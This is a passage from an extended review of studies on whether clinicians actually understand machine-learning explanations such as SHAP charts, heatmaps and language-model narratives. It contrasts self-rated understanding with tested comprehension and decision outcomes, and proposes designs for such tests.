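Later studies have involved practising clinicians but have mostly collected ratings. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, recruited nurses and physicians from critical care and hospital medicine at two American academic centres. The 39 who completed the survey took an average of 48 minutes. Another 23 started but didn't finish, and they may well have included some of those who found the explanations hardest.

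The clinicians read about five patients whom a neural network had flagged as likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The researchers had made these synthetic cases by altering real records, and the explanations came from a real model. For each patient, the clinicians saw three explanations in random order. One was a feature attribution calculated with Integrated Gradients. Another showed which measurements would have to change for the patient to leave the top 5% of risk, and the third was a rule listing conditions that were enough to keep the patient in that top 5%.

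After each explanation, the clinicians rated their agreement with statements from −2 (disagree strongly) to +2 (agree strongly). On whether they understood the explanation, attributions averaged 0.88, the required changes 0.67 and the rules 0.66. On whether they understood how the model worked, the averages were 0.74 for attributions, 0.55 for the required changes and 0.52 for the rules. Since +1 meant "I agree somewhat", even the highest average was slightly below mild agreement. When the clinicians rated each type again at the end, attributions scored 0.85 and the rules 0.82, and the differences between the types were no longer statistically clear.

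Clinicians who trusted machine learning more before the study also gave higher ratings for understanding the explanations, by 0.34 points for each extra point of trust. This estimate is imprecise, but it is larger than the gap of about 0.2 between attributions and the other types of explanation. Clinicians who trust such models may have used more of them and so understand the explanations better, or people who like AI may just rate it more generously in surveys. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which is true.

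Brown and colleagues conclude that clinicians understand all three types of explanation, but the ratings show only that clinicians say they do. It would have been interesting to ask them what the numbers in the attributions meant, because these were much stranger than Joyce's. The researchers had standardised the contributions, so a score of 4.5 beside the amount of oxygen a patient was receiving at 25.8 hours meant that this reading had raised the predicted risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average for all other features and times. The baseline was the median of 100 other patients. The clinicians had read a description of how to interpret each type of explanation, but most of them probably could not have given that definition. They may have rated the attributions as easy because a long bar looks important even to someone who doesn't know what its units are.

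The study also measured behaviour. Before seeing any explanation, the clinicians ranked the five features they thought best indicated that the patient was at high risk, and they could revise the ranking after each explanation. They changed an average of 0.81 positions after an attribution, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after seeing the required changes.

Clinicians looked at a chart and ranked features, but the score doesn't measure comprehension because the question asked for their own opinion of the patient and had no right answer. A nurse who read the chart correctly but disagreed with the model would leave the ranking unchanged, while one who misread it and copied the wrong feature into first place would count as strongly influenced. The figure of 0.81 shows that attributions had a small effect on what clinicians considered important, which Brown and colleagues call influence.

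*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) had reached a similar result with ten doctors at a hospital in Pavia, five from emergency medicine and five from infectious diseases. After watching a training video, each doctor judged ten real Covid-19 patients and a model's predictions of whether they needed admission. The doctors saw a SHAP chart, a small decision tree and a Bayesian network (a diagram of how the features depend on one another). For each, they rated the statement "I find the explanation intuitively understandable" from 1 to 6.

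SHAP got the highest ratings and was the doctors' favourite in 58% of cases. The infectious disease specialists preferred it 72% of the time, but the emergency doctors only 44%. One emergency doctor liked that the tree resembled the mental flowcharts of doctors in that field.

In each of five pairs, two doctors, one from each specialty, rated the same explanations of the same patients, and no pair reached even moderate agreement. If understandability were a property of the chart, they should have agreed more, so the ratings seem to reflect the reader's training and taste at least as much as the explanation. The Bayesian network's poor ratings may also be partly due to the video, which Bergomi and colleagues suspect didn't teach people well enough how to read the diagram.

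Two of the doctors thought aloud while they worked, and both spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart, compared with more than 30 on each tree. Bergomi and colleagues take the short time as a sign that SHAP is easy to use, but the doctors could equally have just found the longest bar and moved on. The doctors also agreed with 86% of the model's predictions, although half were wrong, so a high rating for understandability does not show that they read critically.

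Clinicians' ratings of an explanation can also depend on what they compare it with. The clinicians in Wisconsin, Chicago and Pavia compared attributions with rules, trees and diagrams, and found the attributions easy to understand. The specialists in *A Feature-Augmented Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model for Diagnosing Alzheimer's Disease* compared SHAP alone, a heatmap over a brain scan, and a combination of the two, and found SHAP alone difficult to understand without further explanation. The same paper reports a trust score of 100% for the combined explanation, although only 20% of the experts trusted it fully and the other 80% trusted it conditionally.

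### What reviews count as measuring comprehension

The pattern extends beyond these few studies. Of the 51 studies of medical imaging that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 33 explicitly assessed whether clinicians understood the explanations, more than assessed their usefulness or safety, and 25 of those 33 reported a positive result. The review counts an assessment as explicit if the study used a dedicated instrument, and a rating scale qualifies, so these results are weaker evidence that clinicians understand explanations than they may seem. Bergomi and colleagues' single statement is enough to put their study among the 33.

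Some of the other studies did set structured tasks, but the review doesn't report separately how many clinicians passed a test and how many said an explanation was clear, so the figure of 25 out of 33 can't be turned into a comprehension score. That figure also gives a study with a handful of clinicians the same weight as one with dozens, and about two thirds of the 51 studies had ten or fewer.

In one of the two negative results, radiologists found heatmaps for prostate scans hard to interpret and complained that the maps highlighted the wrong places. They may have understood the maps very well and recognized that they were faulty, but a rating scale for understandability cannot separate a faulty explanation from one that clinicians don't understand.

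Some of the questions do not test understanding. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists items that researchers have used to measure it. In one, clinicians rate the statement "This explanation helps me completely understand why the AI system made the prediction". Another asks how clear the explanation was, and another which explanation helped most. A doctor who has mistaken a removal value for the average risk among similar patients could sincerely agree strongly with the statement, rate the explanation as very clear and choose it as the most helpful.

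A doctor who finds a chart baffling will probably ignore it, so a low rating is useful, and ratings are easy to collect. But a doctor who rates a chart highly may still misread it in any of the ways described so far.

### Comparing the two in the same clinicians

Researchers can check how far ratings differ from actual understanding by measuring both in the same people. *Translating the machine* (Wysocki, Mak and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to doing this with practising clinicians. A single investigator interviewed 27 of them about an AI system that checks optical coherence tomography scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section, for eye damage caused by cancer drugs. The clinicians first learned some basic AI concepts, then worked through realistic cases and answered questions on rating scales.

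According to Ud Din and colleagues, the clinicians' comprehension varied significantly across six types of AI output, and they often overestimated it. The 27 clinicians were 10 ophthalmic specialists, 10 ophthalmic practitioners and 7 oncologists, although the review describes them all as ophthalmologists. An oncologist may struggle with a retinal scan even without AI, so a poor score could reflect unfamiliarity with the images as well as with the explanations.

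Although the clinicians were overconfident in some respects, they generally agreed that they didn't know enough about working with AI and wanted more training. When the system was wrong about a complex case, explanations appropriately lowered experienced clinicians' trust in it but had mixed effects on less experienced clinicians.

Ud Din and colleagues go further and write that self-reported measures systematically overestimate true comprehension and clinical benefit. They cite Wysocki and colleagues' study and an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues, which compared physicians' ratings of how useful explanations were with how much they looked at them. Two studies are weak support for the word "systematically", and only one of them is about comprehension. But the results from students and the public also suggest that self-reports overestimate comprehension, and no study described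 here found that clinicians understood more than they claimed.

### The removal question has yet to be put to these clinicians

In their studies, Rago, Brown, Bergomi and their colleagues never asked participants which feature would change the model's output most if it were removed. The top-feature question in the QCancer study comes close. With a single-feature-removal chart, both questions have the same answer, the feature with the longest bar, so the students would probably have done about as well on a removal question. But the two questions can have different answers with a SHAP chart, and the published scores combine both kinds of explanation. There is no good basis for guessing how the students would have done on a removal question about a pair of features, or about a patient whose chart they hadn't seen.

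Brown and colleagues had almost everything they needed to test whether clinicians understood the explanations. Before and after every explanation, their clinicians ranked the five features of each patient that mattered most to them. The researchers could have asked for the features that mattered most to the model instead, and checked the answers by computing how much the model's estimate depended on each feature. The explanation that listed changes that would bring a patient out of the top 5% could also have supplied some of the correct answers. In one example, it replaced the patient's heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen supply with another patient's values, which amounts to removing four features at once. Before showing it, the researchers could have asked the clinicians whether changing those four features would be enough to bring the patient out of the top 5%.

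## Revising an explanation that clinicians misread

When clinicians fail a test on an explanation, the hospital can often use their wrong answers to revise it instead of abandoning it. Suppose GPs answer three questions about Joyce Acorn's single-feature-removal chart: which feature contributed most, what the 30.8 beside it means, and how far the estimate would fall if she could swallow normally and were 40.

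If many GPs can't name the top feature, the display is the most likely problem. The bars may be in a confusing order, or the labels may be too small. Checking which feature the GPs named instead can help identify other causes. If most of them chose smoking, they may have answered from what they know about cancer of the gullet. In that case, larger labels won't help, and GPs who were shown no explanation would choose smoking about as often.

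GPs who name difficulty swallowing but think it accounts for 30.8 of the 31.9 points can read the display, so the wording needs revising. One option is to print the two estimates instead of the difference between them, as in "32% now, 1% if she swallowed normally". GPs are unlikely to mistake this for a share of a total, but they could still read it as a claim about what curing the symptom would do.

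GPs who expect the estimate to fall by 60 points have added two bars together. A better label can't fix this, because the chart doesn't show how the two features interact. The chart would need an extra line to show that the two changes together lower the estimate by about 31 points.

Researchers have mostly tested simpler revisions, which change an explanation's appearance or wording but add no information about interactions between features. They have also mostly used ratings to judge whether a revision worked.

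### Adding a clinical interpretation

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested the effect of adding a clinical interpretation to a SHAP chart. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. For each case they made a decision, saw a recommendation from a decision support system, and decided again. The system showed its recommendation alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and a clinical interpretation. Each clinician saw all three forms, with six cases for each, and the researchers balanced the order.

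The main outcome was acceptance, which they measured as the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance that a person moves from their first answer towards the recommendation:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{recommendation} - \text{first answer}}$$

If a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, sees a recommendation of six and then orders five, the weight is 3/4, or 0.75. Ignoring the recommendation gives 0 and adopting it completely gives 1. The clinicians also filled in the System Usability Scale, which converts agreement with ten statements into a score from 0 to 100.

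| What clinicians saw | Average weight of advice | Usability |
|---|---|---|
| Result only | about 0.50 | 60.3 |
| Result and SHAP | about 0.61 | 68.5 |
| Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation | about 0.73 | 72.7 |

The interpretation clearly made clinicians more willing to follow the system. But nobody tested whether they understood the SHAP values any better, and the weight of advice can't show that. It rises when a doctor understands the reasons and agrees with them or is impressed by a confident paragraph, whether or not the recommendation is right.

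Three of the individual usability statements come close to measuring comprehension: whether the system was unnecessarily complex, whether the clinician would need technical support, and whether they had to learn a lot before they could use it. Ratings for these three did not differ reliably between the forms. The overall score rose because of other statements, such as wanting to use the system frequently, which went from 2.97 out of 5 for the result-only form to 4.08 for the form with the interpretation.

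Clinicians in surgical departments rated the usability of the three forms at 57.9, 67.9 and 69.1, but their weight of advice hardly changed (0.48, 0.50 and 0.58, with no reliable difference). In emergency departments, weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.83. These subgroups are small, but the surgical results suggest that clinicians can find an explanation more usable without acting on it more.

The study also had no arm that showed clinicians the interpretation without the SHAP chart. If clinicians in such an arm had accepted the recommendation as often as those who saw both, the chart would have added nothing to acceptance.

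### Replacing the chart with text

The QCancer study compared text with a chart only through ratings, which favoured text among the public but not among medical students.

In a 2025 study, Hou and co-workers asked 32 practising clinicians about four ways to explain a model that reads the admission notes of intensive care patients and predicts whether they will die in hospital: LIME, highlighted passages, similar past patients, and a written rationale from a language model. They then recommended when each format is suitable. The study is evidence about clinicians' preferences because, as Brown and colleagues point out, it didn't report how each format affected their understanding of the model.

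### Grouping features by symptom or organ system

In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had good reason to group features, because theirs were single words, and a psychiatrist can't do much with a large SHAP value for a word like "constantly". Their system uses the transcript of a clinical interview to predict whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis. A language model summarises the parts of the interview that deal with each of 15 symptom domains, such as suspiciousness, and a classifier makes the prediction from the summaries. SHAP then gives every word a value.

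Working with clinicians, the researchers averaged the values within each symptom domain and drew one bar per domain. They also tried showing the sentence that contributed most to the prediction, and short narratives that a language model wrote and that included a quotation from the interview. They asked 28 psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants to rate the interpretability of seven formats from 1 to 5.

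| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bars for single words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with words highlighted | 2.50 |
| Bars for symptom domains | 3.71 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| One narrative | 4.08 |
| Symptom bars and one narrative | 4.32 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |

The paper reports statistically clear advantages over both word displays for the four formats with sentences, but not for the symptom bars alone. Adding sentences may therefore have helped more than grouping. These results are based only on ratings, and nobody asked the clinicians which symptom had influenced the classifier most. The questionnaire could also have raised every rating, because it described the system as more than 90% accurate, called this "very exciting", and invited respondents to join the paper as clinical advisers. However, that doesn't easily explain a two-point gap between formats.

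*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a scoping review of hospital staff's views, reports that they preferred features in groups, ordered by contribution to the predicted risk. In intensive care, for example, a designer might group measurements by organ system, with one bar for the lungs and another for the kidneys.

Adding up the removal values of individual features can overstate the bar for a group. Joyce's three symptoms have removal values of 30.8, 22.1 and 11.3, which add up to 64 points, twice her total risk. The correct bar for "symptoms" comes from changing all three at once and running the model again, and it can't be much more than 31 points. SHAP values are safer to add, but averaging them across a group can hide opposing effects. If half the words in a symptom domain raise the prediction and half lower it, the bar may be close to zero even though the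 classifier relied heavily on that domain.

### Showing fewer features and simpler numbers

Of the 39 nurses and physicians Brown and colleagues asked, 30 preferred to see only the top few features with their values. On a similar question about rules, 32 of the 38 who answered preferred a short list of conditions. These answers are also only preferences. The closest thing to a test of whether shorter explanations help is Nofshin and colleagues' experiment with imaginary aliens, in which they helped only the better-scoring half of the participants, and only under time pressure.

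Shortening a list of features also removes information a clinician might want. If Joyce's chart showed only her top three features, a GP couldn't learn from it that BMI lowers her estimate or that smoking adds 17.7 points. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, based on interviews with 15 German cardiovascular professionals, suggests showing a quick overview first and making the details available to anyone who wants them. A researcher who tests such a design should record how many people open the details, because those who don't will have seen only the overview.

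The scoping review also found that staff preferred whole-number percentages for predicted risk and were confused by decimals, negative values and outputs that didn't sum to 100%. Joyce's removal values have all three problems. Rounding 30.793 to 31 does little harm unless two features are nearly tied, but making the values sum to 100 would be a serious mistake. If BMI were dropped and the other five bars rescaled to sum to 100%, difficulty swallowing would get 28%. A GP would reasonably conclude that Joyce's estimate would be about a quarter lower if she swallowed normally, when it would be about 97% lower. The tidier chart would encourage the misreading that the definition question is meant to catch.

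### Showing change over time

Intensive care doctors need to know whether a patient is getting better or worse, but an ordinary SHAP chart shows only one moment. *Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk* describes a 2026 study by Xian, Mehandjiev and co-workers that tried to fix this and, unusually, tested whether clinicians understood the explanations. Their model used six hours of data on ten variables, such as heart rate and oxygen supply, to predict whether a patient would need a breathing tube within the next hour.

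The researchers designed three displays of the model's SHAP values over time: a force plot, which shows contributions pushing the prediction up or down from a starting value; a bar chart; and a heatmap that combined the contributions with the patient's measurements. They recruited clinicians through an online platform and kept 206 responses. The survey included rating scales and seven multiple-choice comprehension questions.

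| Display | Comprehension score | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Force plot | 92% | 30% |
| Bar chart | 90% | 15% |
| Heatmap | 76% | about 55% |

The clinicians preferred the heatmap, although it was the display they understood worst. They also rated it highest for usefulness and ease of use, so a hospital that chose a display by vote or questionnaire would pick the one its staff were most likely to misread.

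The heatmap may have scored lowest partly because it contains more information than the other two displays, which could have made its questions harder. Clinicians might also learn to read it with practice. With only seven questions for three displays, one awkward question could account for much of the gap. The heatmap probably had more questions than the others, because the overall average was 78%, whereas weighting the three scores equally would give 86%. A fairer comparison would ask the same questions about all three displays, for example which variable had raised the risk most over the past two hours. Even so, these results are the best evidence here that an explanation's format affects tested comprehension, and that ratings can be a misleading guide to it.

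### Training the reader

A hospital can also leave the chart as it is and teach clinicians to read it. A brief explanation of the chart helped some clinicians in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, although nobody measured the improvement.

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, the prostate cancer study that used a training video, shows how easily a check after training can be too lenient. The check had four true-or-false questions and six multiple-choice ones about an example SHAP bar plot. For instance, clinicians had to find the patient's age at diagnosis and type of treatment, and name the feature most important to the model. A doctor can answer all of those questions correctly and still believe that a SHAP value is a share of the risk. The study used the check to make sure clinicians understood the task, which is sensible, but it didn't compare scores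 before and after the video.

To test whether training corrects the misreading, a researcher could give half the clinicians the lesson and the other half an equally long lesson on another topic, then ask both groups definition and simulation questions. The researcher should repeat the questions a month later, because staff will still be using the chart after their memory of the lesson has faded.

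### Explanations that read better and say less

Language models can turn any SHAP chart into a paragraph. For Joyce, one might write, "The high estimate reflects difficulty swallowing, age and indigestion, a pattern that warrants prompt investigation." Many GPs would prefer this to six bars, but it has no numbers or baseline, leaves out BMI, and ends with medical advice that isn't in QCancer's output. The same sentence would also fit almost any model that estimated a high risk for Joyce.

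The CHiRPE narratives describe the patient but contain almost no information about how the classifier used what the patient said. SHAP determines which symptom and sentence each narrative is about. A language model then rewrites an excerpt from the interview as a clinician-friendly paragraph describing that symptom, but its prompt contains no SHAP values. Clinicians who rate these narratives as highly interpretable may therefore be judging them as case notes rather than as explanations of the model. In an automated check, 6.76% of the statements in the narratives also contradicted their source.

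Clinicians may even push designers in this direction by asking for plausible explanations, since a language model can make nearly anything sound plausible. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a system with SHAP explanations that 112 clinicians and developers evaluated. The developers emphasised whether the model was interpretable, while the clinicians wanted clinically plausible explanations.

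Such reports easily get favourable ratings. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports that a language model had written from the SHAP values for normal and abnormal heartbeats. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction, and nine would have been comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The survey didn't test whether they could identify what had driven a prediction.

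In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what these narratives add. In the subtitle, they call them "trust heuristics rather than decision aids". The respondents were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, rather than people, and the same two models had written the narratives. They answered questions about a model that forecast a French household's weekly electricity use, making 2,730 judgements in five experiments based on 60 weeks of data.

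In one experiment, respondents estimated how large the forecast's error was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the forecasting model's accuracy statistics, and 39.2% when they also had a narrative. In another, the researchers changed the three most influential features and asked whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. Respondents were right 53.3% of the time without the narrative and 57.9% with it. Neither difference was statistically clear, though the intervals are wide enough to include a modest benefit.

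A placebo experiment used narratives written for a different week as the placebo. Accuracy was 45.0% with no narrative, 47.9% with the correct narrative and 45.8% with the placebo, again with no clear difference. Average confidence was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 out of 5, respectively. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence whatever its content. The results are consistent with that, but the effect is tiny, and for the placebo it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

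The most worrying result came when they altered the household's past consumption so that the forecasts were misleading. Respondents recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without narratives, but only 15% with them. On the unaltered weeks, respondents correctly called the forecast reliable 95.0% of the time without a narrative and 98.3% with one. In both cases, the narrative about tripled the odds that respondents would call a forecast reliable. It seems to have increased trust in both kinds of forecast without helping respondents tell good ones from bad.

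These percentages are a poor guide to how clinicians would do, because Hong and Roth found that explanations helped language models far more than they helped people. There is some evidence of the same risk in people. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 found that explanations from language models increased people's confidence even when the model was wrong, and that people often found vague rationales more convincing. Clinicians resisted incorrect advice better than others did. Digital Health Insights reports that physicians' confidence matched their correctness better when they had such explanations. Medical knowledge may protect readers from being misled by a persuasive explanation of a disease, but it is less likely to do so when the explanation is about a model.

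### Testing the new version

A revised explanation needs a new test with new clinicians, because the original ones have already had practice with the test. Half of the new clinicians, chosen at random, should get the old version and half the new one, with the same patients and questions. The answer key should still come from the model. If the researcher takes it from the rewritten text, a narrative that leaves out BMI will appear to have no faults.

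The questions should cover what clinicians understood in the old version as well as what they misread. A shorter chart might raise the score for naming the top feature but sharply lower the score for identifying the feature that reduces the risk, and an overall average could hide that drop. If a new label resembles the correct definition in the answer options, the researcher should reword the options so that clinicians can't answer by matching words.

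The number of clinicians depends on the size of the improvement that matters. Suppose 40% chose the right definition with the old wording and the researcher hopes for 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference with one question per person, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.6 - 0.4)^2} \approx 94$$

clinicians. If each answers eight comparable questions, and the answers from one person have a correlation of 0.2, about 28 per version are enough.

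A test of a narrative also needs a placebo arm. A suitable placebo is a fluent summary of Joyce's own record, written by a person or machine that hasn't seen the attributions. A paragraph about another patient, like the ones Lukassen and colleagues used, wouldn't work because a GP would notice at once that it wasn't about Joyce. If GPs answer questions about QCancer equally well with either text, they have learned nothing useful about the model from the narrative.

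Another check uses two models that give Joyce the same estimate for different reasons, one relying mainly on her difficulty swallowing and the other on her age. The researcher produces a narrative for each and asks clinicians which model would change its estimate more if she were 40. If they do no better than chance with the narratives but answer correctly from the original charts, the rewriting has removed information the explanation was supposed to provide.

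## Checking whether comprehension improves decisions

Revising an explanation until GPs pass a comprehension test doesn't guarantee that they will make better decisions with it. They might read every bar in the chart correctly and still refer the same patients they would have referred without it. To test whether decisions improve, researchers have to score the GPs' decisions as well as their answers about the chart, and include patients for whom the model is wrong.

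### From the chart to the referral

Suppose QCancer gives a 62-year-old man a risk of 12%. Smoking has the longest bar on his single-feature-removal chart, at 10 points, because someone mistakenly recorded him as a heavy smoker. He has never smoked, so his estimate should be 2%, which is below the 3% referral threshold. The chart can help his GP avoid an unnecessary referral, but only if the GP completes five steps.

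| Step | What the GP does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Finds the smoking bar | Looks only at the 12% |
| Grasp | Sees that the estimate would be 2% for a non-smoker | Thinks that 10% of smokers have this cancer |
| Notice | Realises that this patient has never smoked | Finds smoking a sensible reason and doesn't check it |
| Doubt | Stops relying on the 12% | Assumes that the model has other grounds for concern |
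| Choose | Corrects the entry and doesn't refer him | Refers him anyway, to be safe |

A comprehension test covers the first two steps. The other three depend more on medical knowledge, time and attitude to risk.

Losses at each step multiply. Take 100 GPs who would all follow a wrong prediction if they saw no explanation. Suppose 80% of them read the chart, 40% of those grasp it, 50% of those notice the bad reason, 60% of those doubt the prediction, and 70% of those choose correctly. These percentages are invented, but they show how small the final effect can be:

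$$0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.067$$

The chart corrects about seven decisions in 100. If better wording doubled the share of clinicians who understand it, from 40% to 80%, the chart would correct about seven more. A small study of decisions could easily miss that improvement, even though the gain in comprehension would be very large.

The steps aren't strictly necessary, though. A GP who wrongly takes the 10 points to be smoking's share of the 12 will still conclude that 2 points remain, and so will reach the right decision despite using the wrong definition. In other cases, even a GP who reads the chart perfectly can't reach the right decision. If Joyce Acorn had a normal endoscopy last week, for example, her estimate is too high for a reason her chart doesn't show.

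### Wrong predictions and three arms

A decision test needs to mix correct predictions with ones the researcher knows are wrong. If every prediction is correct, a doctor who always follows the model gets a perfect score. The wrong predictions should include some where the explanation shows the model's poor reason and some where it doesn't. Results for the two kinds should be reported separately, because an explanation can directly expose only the first.

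To tell whether a prediction is wrong, researchers need an independent answer, such as a biopsy result. Treatment decisions often have no single right answer, but researchers can agree beforehand on which advice would be dangerous. For the 2024 study *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, three doctors designed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Other doctors who tried out the cases agreed with the "safe" and "unsafe" labels 93% of the time.

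The test needs three arms. Clinicians in the first see no AI output, those in the second see only the prediction, and those in the third see the prediction with its explanation. The difference in decisions between the first two arms is the effect of the prediction, and the difference between the last two is the effect of adding the explanation. Without the second arm, a researcher may credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the prediction.

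A fourth arm can check whether the content of the explanation matters. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a version of this. The researchers shuffled the features and their contributions in 10 cases, had experts check that the results were implausible, and showed them to doctors beside the model's recommended insulin dose without saying that anything was wrong. If doctors accept the dose as readily with a shuffled explanation as with the real one, they are probably not using its content. Shuffled explanations would be an unfair placebo in a comprehension test, but they are suitable here because the aim is to see whether doctors object to them.

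The researcher should report clinicians' accuracy separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. An explanation that makes clinicians follow the model more often will improve their decisions when the model is right and worsen them when it is wrong, so their overall accuracy depends on how many cases of each kind the researcher included.

### Predicting the model and deciding with it

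Experiments with lay people give good reason to check whether comprehension improves decisions, even though this takes much more work than assuming that people who can answer questions about a model will also use it well.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested two explanations in both ways. A simulated AI classified photographs of meals by whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. One explanation showed four plates that the AI had identified as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

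In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, using explanations based on either similar plates or ingredients. They were right 64% of the time with both types. When the explanation contained a mistake, such as apples recognised as avocados, they were right 40% of the time with similar plates and 41% with ingredients. Based on this experiment alone, the two types of explanation would have seemed equally good.

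In the second experiment, 102 people made their own decisions about the fat. Accuracy was 46% without AI, 68% with the recommendation alone and 74% with an explanation as well. The two explanations again did about equally well overall, but not when the AI was wrong:

| AI's recommendation | With similar plates | With a list of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 78% | 81% |
| Wrong | 63% | 48% |

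Which explanation is better depends on how often the AI is right. If *q* is that share, the two give the same overall accuracy when

$$0.78q + 0.63(1-q) = 0.81q + 0.48(1-q), \qquad q \approx 0.83$$

The similar plates work better when the AI is less accurate, and the ingredients work better when it is more accurate. The exact accuracy at which this changes is unreliable, because the 3-point gap in the top row could be due to chance, but the calculation shows why an average from one mix of cases won't hold for another.

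Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the two experiments gave different results because the tasks required different amounts of mental effort. People have to study an AI's explanation to predict its decision, but they can decide about a meal without looking at the explanation. A removal question beside Joyce's chart likewise makes a GP look at bars that she might skip in a clinic. Even asking people to think aloud may make them pay more attention to explanations. When 11 people thought aloud while making decisions, their preferences resembled those from the prediction task.

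Different people predicted the AI and made decisions, in separate experiments, so the results can't show whether people who predict the AI well also make good decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured both in the same people. In its first experiment, 1,250 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model. The model used two or eight features, and participants either saw its formula or didn't. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

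People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature version's output, although following it would have improved their estimates.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. Participants who were shown the formula could see why, yet they corrected the price less than those who weren't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

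The result for the odd apartment doesn't show that understanding a model makes people worse at catching its mistakes, because the comparison combined both formulas, and the people who saw the longer one were the worst of all at predicting the model. Later experiments suggest that people were so busy with the formula that they overlooked the bathrooms. The disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared when a line of text pointed out that the apartment was unusual. People also corrected the model better when they had estimated every price themselves before seeing the model.

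Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, directly tested whether people notice that one model is worse than another. They showed 796 people bar charts of feature contributions for two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings in New York, and asked them to pick the better model. One model was trained on New York listings. The other was less accurate because it was trained on Los Angeles listings. Some participants saw placebo charts with random bars.

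With SHAP charts, people chose the right model 61.6% of the time, compared with 54.8% for a placebo chart of random bars. In the version with more features, SHAP reached 69.5% and the random bars 60.2%. Participants shown random bars had probably just picked the model with the smaller error on the listing, which the screen also displayed and which gave the right answer in six of the ten comparisons. A chart of the weights in a simple regression model did worse than random bars in that version, at 46.7%. Feature attributions can therefore help people spot a bad model, but the help is modest and depends on the data.

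### When clinicians get bad advice

Medicine differs from judging meals and apartments, and clinicians know far more about their patients than most people know about New York property. In 2023, Jabbour and co-workers tested whether that knowledge protects clinicians from being misled by a biased model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment, in which 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. A model rated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

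Some of the models were reasonably accurate, and the researchers had deliberately biased others. One of these gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The clinicians were right about 73% of the time on their own. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) gives the figure for biased predictions with explanations, and the other three figures come from the university.

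| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Biased predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11 points, and adding heatmaps reduced that loss by only about 2 points. This is the most troubling result for anyone who hopes that explanations will be a safeguard, because some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it even though the heatmap they were shown highlighted areas outside the lungs.

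The diagnoses alone can't show where the clinicians went wrong. They may not have looked at the heatmap, or may not have known that the colours marked what the model relied on. They may also have known this and assumed that the model had found something subtle in the bones. Jabbour thinks a clinician has to understand "what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself".

*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) reports the details needed to separate the model's right advice from its wrong advice. In the study, 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, judged from brain scans whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma. They gave an answer, saw the model's prediction, answered again, saw a heatmap, and gave a final answer. Their average accuracy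 rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% after they also saw the heatmap. The last increase could easily be due to chance. The model's own accuracy was 88.0%.

The researchers also counted how often the surgeon and the model were each right, which makes it possible to split the 759 decisions:

| Surgeons' accuracy | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
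| Model right (670 decisions) | 86.0% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| Model wrong (89 decisions) | 56.2% | 47.2% | 48.3% |

The prediction helped surgeons in the top row and hurt them in the bottom row, leading them to change 36 wrong answers to right ones and 8 right answers to wrong ones. The heatmap then led them to change only 13 answers, 9 for the better and 4 for the worse. When the model was wrong, the heatmap produced a net gain of one correct decision.

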